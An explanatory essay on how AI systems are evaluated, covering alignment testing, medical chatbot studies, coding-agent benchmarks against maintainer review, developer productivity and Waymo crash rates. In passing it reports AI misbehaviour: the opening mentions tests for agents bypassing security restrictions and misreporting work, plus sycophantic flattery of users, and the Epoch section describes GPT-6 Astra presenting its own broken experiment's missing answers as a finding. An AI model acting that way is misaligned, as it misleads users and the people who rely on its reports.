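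Some of the alignment tests in this process look for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others test how a new model would behave by replaying records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods suit an agent that might break into a computer system or misreport its work, but a chatbot that tells people their bad ideas are good can do harm without breaking any security rule. It is hard to tell from the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra how sycophantic such a model would have to be before OpenAI refused to release it.

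## Medical chatbots: exam scores, real users and test format

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and a company or health service that wants to offer the public a chatbot for medical advice can honestly cite those scores. But these exams don't involve users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use the chatbots benefit from the models' medical knowledge, and found that they mostly did not.

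### From the model's answer to the user's

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient, for example a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

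The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. Control group members used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no user involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
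|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in somewhat less than half of its answers, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all groups, about 43 percent of answers on the course of action were right, when guessing would have given 20 percent.

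The worst result therefore concerns the less important measure, naming a condition. People name a condition mostly to decide what to do about it, and someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind is still in the right place. A fair verdict would be that the chatbots did not help people choose what to do, which mattered most. The models' own advice was part of the reason. Working alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average but picked the best course of action in only 56.3 percent, so testing them on the choice of action would have produced much less impressive results even without users. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions and the worst at choosing a course of action.

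The right answers got lost in two places. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with users than when the models were given the full scenario. Users often left things out, as patients do. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

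An even larger share, at least 34 points, was lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The chatbot suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and only 34 percent of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions users then listed, 39 percent were right, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A reviewer who checked the transcripts only for whether the chatbot had mentioned the right condition would have missed this loss.

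### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing-exam questions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 percent, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

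Developers can also have another LLM play the patient, which is quick and needs no ethics review. The simulated patients did better than the real people, with 60.7 percent naming a relevant condition and 57.3 percent choosing the best course of action. They were also strangely uniform, as all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real people were only slightly more likely to choose the right course of action in scenarios that were easy for simulated patients, and no more likely to name a relevant condition.

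The two losses correspond to different faults in an evaluation. One is changed conditions. The model is tested on complete, well-written cases, and it does worse on the same measure, naming a relevant condition, when a real person supplies the facts. The other is a poor proxy. What the model writes is a poor guide to what the user will conclude, and better test cases would not fix that. The licensing exam has both faults. They matter even without adding a new objective, since the purpose was presumably to help the public from the start.

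Participants used these models between August and October 2024, well before GPT-5. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Users would probably benefit from a model that asks better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a layperson's complaint and a properly formulated case the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history, but before the physical examination, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

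The participants were also paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. A person with a real headache might read the chatbot's reply more carefully, or be too frightened to read it properly.

### One letter for an emergency

Exam scores overstated how well the chatbots worked with real users. A more recent dispute is about whether the format of a test may have made one chatbot look worse than it is.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had collected 960 answers from it. Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care, and to under-triage is to recommend less urgent care than the patient needs. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and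 sex, adding obstacles to getting care, or adding a friend who says it's nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get seen in a day or two
- D: go straight to an emergency department

It under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies. The researchers concluded that outsiders should at least see evidence that such tools are safe in emergencies before widespread release. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the design and methods rigorous and thought the under-triage probably reflected the model's training data.

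The figure is based on 64 answers about two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health got 33 of them wrong, and 28 of those were about asthma. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it got all 128 answers right. Including those would have lowered the error rate to 17 percent. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails in real emergencies, because the cases were not a sample of the emergencies people have. Still, sending someone in respiratory failure home for a day is a serious mistake, even if the chatbot handles other emergencies correctly.

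### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the failure came from the test itself. Ramaswamy's prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter and use only the information in the message, and did not allow it to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro had published a first experiment with two colleagues in March. They gave five leading models an asthma case from their own set, 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times letting the models answer in their own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 runs with letters and in all 25 without. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 6 runs with letters and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both did in all 25 without. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all 17 of the researchers' cases,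 the models scored 6.4 percentage points higher with natural messages and free answers. The paper concluded that the evaluation format, rather than the models' capability, caused the failures.

The same group then ran a stricter experiment and got the opposite result. An LLM rewrote Ramaswamy's 60 descriptions the way a patient might talk, and a doctor checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency. Six models answered in four formats. Two of the six also judged which letter each free-text answer corresponded to.

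| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here the letters made the models look safer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier claim does not hold in general, and they added "only" to the paper's title. The format can still change the result substantially, in a direction that is hard to predict.

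The experiment does not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely. The product was not available where the researchers live, so they tested six other models, and they used only the plain version of each case, without the reassuring friend or the other variations. ChatGPT Health had made one mistake in four answers on the plain versions of the four emergencies, and 32 mistakes in 60 answers on the versions that the six models were not given. Some of that difference is probably chance, since ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case without test results in every version except the plain one. The emergency figures for the six models are also uncertain, because each is based on at most 48 answers to four cases.

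Comparing the formats is also difficult because the model generated new answers for each one. A change in the score could mean that the model gave different advice or that the LLM judges graded the same advice differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these two explanations.

### Advice that depends on an "if"

All the free-text answers that counted as failures were one level too low, at C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", which is sooner than C and later than D, or for conditional advice. The LLM judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they chose C.

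About 60 percent of all the free-text answers were conditional in this way, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. A doctor reviewed 23 answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and considered 20 of them safe. On 15 contested answers, the doctor's own choice of letter fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between doctors. In the clearest example, the asthma case, Ramaswamy's three doctors, working from published guidelines, agreed that it had to be an emergency, but the reviewing doctor did not.

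Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They accepted that a single-letter answer leaves out hedged advice. Citing the Oxford study, they argued that their test was if anything too easy, because real patients describe their symptoms badly and misapply good advice. This is reasonable about patients but incomplete, since a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of what the patient left out.

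The Oxford results are a better reason to be careful with conditional advice. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is safe for a patient who owns a meter, uses it and remembers the instruction. Bean's participants left about half of the chatbot's correct suggestions out of their answers, and those suggestions were simpler than this one. The letter a model picks on a test is a proxy for its advice, which is itself a proxy for where the patient ends up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would like to see tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. Such tests would measure the advice better, but only a test with people can show what they do with it.

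Newer models still under-triage some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 answers on high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. Asking the chatbot how sure it is does not help either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6 percent of the confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

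### Fewer prescriptions and less satisfied patients

All of these tests used invented cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a trial with real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked an outpatient appointment online with a participating doctor, half received a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms before the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 17 percent of the visits for which they had the link. The results below compare everyone who had the link with everyone who did not, across 11,666 visits.

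| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | Down 4.6 points, from about 87% |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | Up 2.7 points, from about 23% |
| Return visits within two weeks | Down 1.2 points (borderline) |
| Total spending | No significant change |
| Patients "very satisfied" with the visit | 83.3%, against about 86% |
| Patients who intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice | 84.5%, against 90% |
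| Patients who bought the medicine and completed the tests | No meaningful difference |

People could read these results correctly and still disagree about whether to approve the chatbot. A health ministry that wants fewer antibiotics prescribed would be pleased, because antibiotic prescriptions also fell. A hospital manager whose bonus depends on patient satisfaction would not be pleased, and an insurer would be indifferent.

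Even the result for adherence depended on how it was measured. Patients with the link were less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice, but hospital records show that they bought their medicines and had their tests just as often. The records seem to be better evidence of what patients did, although they can't show whether anyone took the pills. Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and those with access to the chatbot answered less often, so the drop in satisfaction is fairly weak evidence. Doctors tended to find that patients who might have used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly.

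A fall in prescribing is good only if patients did not need the drugs. That is plausible, since overprescribing is common in China. But Chen and colleagues cannot rule out that some patients missed treatment they needed or that the extra tests were a waste, and they decline to say whether the chatbot did good overall. The fall in return visits is encouraging, but patients may simply have felt less need to come back. A follow-up of patients' health would be better evidence of whether the chatbot helped than any of the measures in the table.

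### Prepared patients and good advice

Satisfaction went the other way in a trial that Google published in October. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) covered 802 American adults who used a chatbot in the Google Health app before seeing a clinician. Some used a chatbot instructed to guide them through a structured preparation, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. In the structured group, 73.8 percent felt prepared for the visit and 74.0 percent were satisfied, compared with 57.0 and 62.0 percent in the other group.

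The two trials do not really conflict, because Google asked people how satisfied they were with the chatbot, while the Sichuan survey asked about the visit to the doctor. When the Sichuan researchers asked users about the chatbot itself, 84 percent rated it very helpful. Patients can like using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment and still be disappointed by a nine-minute visit. The trials also used different comparators. Google compared two chatbots, so its trial cannot show whether either was better than no chatbot.

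Feeling prepared is also meant to lead to a better appointment, but there is little evidence on whether it does. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a clinician. Among them, 71.7 percent of the structured group and 69.2 percent of the others had raised the topics they had prepared, a difference too small to interpret with so few people.

Three doctors separately rated a sample of the conversations. They found the structured ones more comprehensive (67.2 percent against 50.6) and about equally safe. The doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, and Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. They are probably right, but they tested for at least a moderate correlation and could have missed a weak one. The doctors also rated more than nine in ten conversations safe, which left few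 unsafe ones for patients to notice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Ten laypeople liked the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally, while five doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm.

Google's AMIE system takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, which suggests that a system that asks its own questions can get enough information from real people. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But the clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, every patient went on to see a doctor, and there was no control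 group, so the study does not show that patients could safely use AMIE by themselves.

Independent reviewers found AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. A hospital that considered only diagnosis and safety would have rated AMIE and the doctors about equal.

### What the tests leave out

Chen and colleagues think their chatbot's effects came from the way it gave advice. When it brought up diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent for antibiotics. Six other widely used models showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to liability, since a company may face a lawsuit over a drug its chatbot recommended, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary scan. OpenAI's Model Spec does list protecting the company from legal harm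 as an aim. But a chatbot designed only to benefit patients would also be cautious about recommending antibiotics to someone it can't examine, so liability need not be the whole explanation.

A chatbot that recommends too many tests would probably pass an evaluation for dangerous advice. The evaluation omits the cost of those tests to everyone else, and measuring dangerous advice better would not add it. This missing objective is a different problem from the one with the exam scores, or with the hospital risk score that used cost as a proxy for illness. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) takes a step towards including more objectives by scoring triage tools on their communication with patients and their summaries for clinicians as well as on accuracy. It found trade-offs that a single measure would have hidden.

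Many gaps in medical benchmarks come from missing cases rather than from the choice of objectives. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5 percent of the questions concerned managing a chronic disease, though chronic conditions are the main reason for 39 percent of visits to American doctors' offices. Only 5.2 percent included laboratory results. A model that does well on such a benchmark may do badly with an older patient's list of medicines because the test cases differ from those in actual use. Developers can correct this by adding cases. Rajkomar and colleagues do not claim that models are worse at the missing cases, only that the benchmarks provide no evidence either way.

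Suicidal thoughts and self-harm made up less than 0.7 percent of the questions, and evaluations of these cases can also leave out an objective. One of Ramaswamy's invented patients was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 answers. The researchers' doctors accepted that level of urgency as reasonable, so its triage record was perfect. The researchers also checked whether it displayed its banner with a crisis line number. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results.

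## Coding agents: passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

Software should be easier to evaluate than medical advice, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Companies that build coding agents (AI systems that write and change software with little supervision) often report the share of programming tasks on which an agent's code passes automated tests. Maintainers, the people who look after real software projects, also want code that works, but they reject a lot of code that passes the tests.

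### What the tests check

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, was for a long time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Each task starts from a real bug report or request that a developer has already resolved. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs the tests that the developer wrote for the fix, which the agent has not seen, along with older tests that check whether anything else has broken. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass.

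Checking whether code passes tests takes little effort and gives the same result whoever does it, but it covers only what the code does when it runs. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it. Maintainers may have to work with the code for years, so they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions, and come with its own documentation and tests.

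The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an early idea of how much maintainers' wishes beyond passing tests matter. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the 15 changes they reviewed was fit to merge as it stood. Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

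These changes still had some value. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed the tests, while the original maintainers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves.

### What four maintainers accepted

METR's own staff reviewed the code in that small study. In a larger study, published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects review 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. It asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the standard a little easier than usual.

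Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and some rejections reflect taste or mood. To account for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

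The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted about 23 percent, or about 33 percent after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected a little under half of the changes that passed, even allowing for their own inconsistency.

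The baseline of 68 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains at both ends of the range. Minor flaws don't fully explain the gap either. METR tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85 percent of the human changes met. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

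### Why they said no

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking something else in the project or not fixing the reported problem, although these changes had passed the tests.

If a change passes the tests but does not fix the bug, the tests are a poor proxy for working code, and better tests would help. If the code works but nobody can maintain it, the benchmark has instead left out an objective that maintainers have, and more tests of the code's behaviour will not add it.

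The omission can change which model looks best. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 39 minutes and Claude Opus 4's was 35 when success meant passing the automated tests, but GPT-5's was 2 minutes and Claude Opus 4's was 4 when success meant being accepted by maintainers. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, which fits this reversal. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so a two-minute difference is too small to justify choosing one supplier over another, but the drop from more than half an hour to a few minutes is much better established.

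METR also reports what it calls weak evidence, from only five models, that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, which would mean that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate progress. The difference was 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, so one this large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

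The most important limitation is that the agents could not revise their first attempt, as they could in actual use, and this made them look worse. A human contributor who is asked to follow a project's naming conventions fixes the names and resubmits the pull request, and an agent could probably do the same. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

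The review was also artificial because the maintainers looked at old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be taken as an estimate for current models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

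### Tests that fail good code

METR's study suggests that test scores are too generous, but tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after deciding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of those tasks to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

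Some of the tests check for details that the task never mentioned. For instance, if the hidden test looks for a function with a particular name, an agent that solves the problem properly under another name will fail. Some task descriptions omit a requirement or mislead the agent, with the same effect. But OpenAI also found tests that check too little and pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, more than twice as often as the AI agents did.

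The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 percent. The current top score must therefore include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Loose tests would explain some of these passes, but a model might also guess the missing detail, or its training data might include the original fix. Whatever the explanation, a buyer can't correct the score by adding or subtracting a few points for bad tests.

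Unfairly strict tests probably don't explain much of METR's result. Maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one of those tasks. Because the sample is small, the true share of such tasks could be close to a fifth. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so it plausibly had fewer of them.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. A firm buying a coding agent should worry about tests that pass faulty code, because it may pay for code that doesn't work. OpenAI also uses such scores in its safety decisions, where tests that reject correct code are the greater danger because they can make a model look less capable than it is.

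### Grading real work by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tried to avoid these problems by having models do its staff's work and grading the results by hand. The tasks go beyond coding to graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders hold the models' work to the same standards as a human employee's, and that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

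In the first round, published in October, the two best models each averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues still call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, set their word limits so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. An automated test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed it.

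*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round from November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart when Epoch graded their work by hand. A firm relying on the index would have no reason to prefer either model, but a firm relying on the grades would. A firm that wanted to stop checking the work would choose neither, because none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task.

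The index is sometimes more informative. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, the previous pair of models, which tied when Epoch graded them by hand. Even then, a buyer interested only in programming would have reversed the order, since Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks.

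Hand grading has weaknesses too. The first round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few could noticeably move an average. Epoch's graders also judge by Epoch's preferences, and another employer might not mind a cluttered chart. But a firm could hand-grade AI output on its own tasks by its own standards, and it would probably learn more from that than from Epoch's scores.

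### Twice as many merged changes

These evaluations all measure what an agent produces by itself. Most firms give coding tools to their developers, so they also need to know how the tools affect the firm's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a target for each engineer to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year.

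The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attributed a rise of about 50 percent to developers' own use of AI tools. They put AI's full effect somewhere between that and the whole doubling.

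The company could easily have missed its target, since earlier studies had found everything from a 19 percent slowdown to a 56 percent speed-up. But its choice of measure meant that a decline in code review would not count against the tools. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

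Acceptance at this company therefore increasingly meant that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, or that a colleague had approved it without comment. In METR's study, it meant that a maintainer had read the code and was content to have it in the project. The same measure can become a worse proxy while the evaluation is still running. Open-source projects give weaker evidence of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares human review rates in AI-related projects and finds a typical gap of 8.1 points between AI-assisted changes and others, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

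Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, are a possible check on quality. At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverted fell slightly, but the number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its old level because there were so many more changes. An evaluation based on the share would therefore show a small improvement even though engineers had more bad changes to undo. Neither figure includes undiscovered defects, and people who read less of the code may find fewer of them. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

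### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work from code changes through to software releases and app use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using a sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work, rose by 180 percent. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases of finished software rose by 30 percent. In four large app stores, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps did not.

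The comparison slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rise by 140 percent, which is still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

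Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and faster typing does not speed this up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified illustration, suppose that code X and human effort H count equally towards finished work Y. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

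Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1 and H stays at 1, doubling the code (X) raises finished work by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

The app store result is harder to interpret because Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where success has little to do with downloads.

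### What a firm would decide

A firm that looked at just one of these measures could reach very different decisions:

| Measure | Evidence | Decision it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | About 58% of tasks in METR's study | Let agents make routine repairs by themselves |
| Changes acceptable to a maintainer | About 23% of the same tasks, or 33% adjusted | Use agents, but have a person read every change |
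| Changes merged per developer | Roughly doubled (He and colleagues) | Adopt widely and plan for twice the output |
| Share of changes later reverted | Slightly lower (He and colleagues) | Accept less human review |
| Software released | Up 30% (Demirer and colleagues) | Adopt, with modest plans |
| Use of new apps | No increase (Demirer and colleagues) | Wait |

The figures come from different models, firms and years, so they can't be combined into a single forecast, but they show which decisions depend on the choice of measure.

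The decision to buy the tools at all depends less on the choice of objective than the table suggests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the main tool cost $856 per developer in April 2026. If a developer costs a firm $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it makes their work about 6 percent more valuable, leaving aside the extra time that colleagues spend on review. A firm that valued merged changes or releases would buy it. Only a firm that judged the tool by how much its apps were used, and expected that use to grow no more than it did in the app stores, would refuse.

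The number of developers to employ is much more sensitive to the choice of output measure. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and put more people on the later stages of the work. Suppose merged changes have doubled and a firm with 100 developers wants to keep its output constant. It needs about 50 developers if it measures output by merged changes, but about 77 if it measures output by releases. Using merged changes would therefore lead it to let 27 more people go, including some reviewers, when it already had too few.

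## Robotaxi: crash rates, school buses and emergency scenes

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, can be judged by how often people get hurt, which is much closer to what people ultimately care about than a coding agent's test score. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes detailed figures, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency crews, and a crash rate includes these incidents only if they lead to a crash.

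### Injury crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates a crash rate for each level of severity by dividing the number of crashes, whoever was at fault, by the miles driven. It calculates the rates for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways.

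The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a single company's fleet. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. For the any-injury figure, it adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes estimated to go unreported to the police.

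| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |

The first row implies about three serious crashes for Waymo, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent because of chance, even if the benchmark is exactly right. The second row is based on many more crashes, so errors in the benchmark probably matter more than chance. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

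Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable one.

### What outside researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

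The local results vary more. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but that comparison was based on two crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower for all crashes and about 76 percent lower for injury crashes, while Waymo's own figures show a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there.

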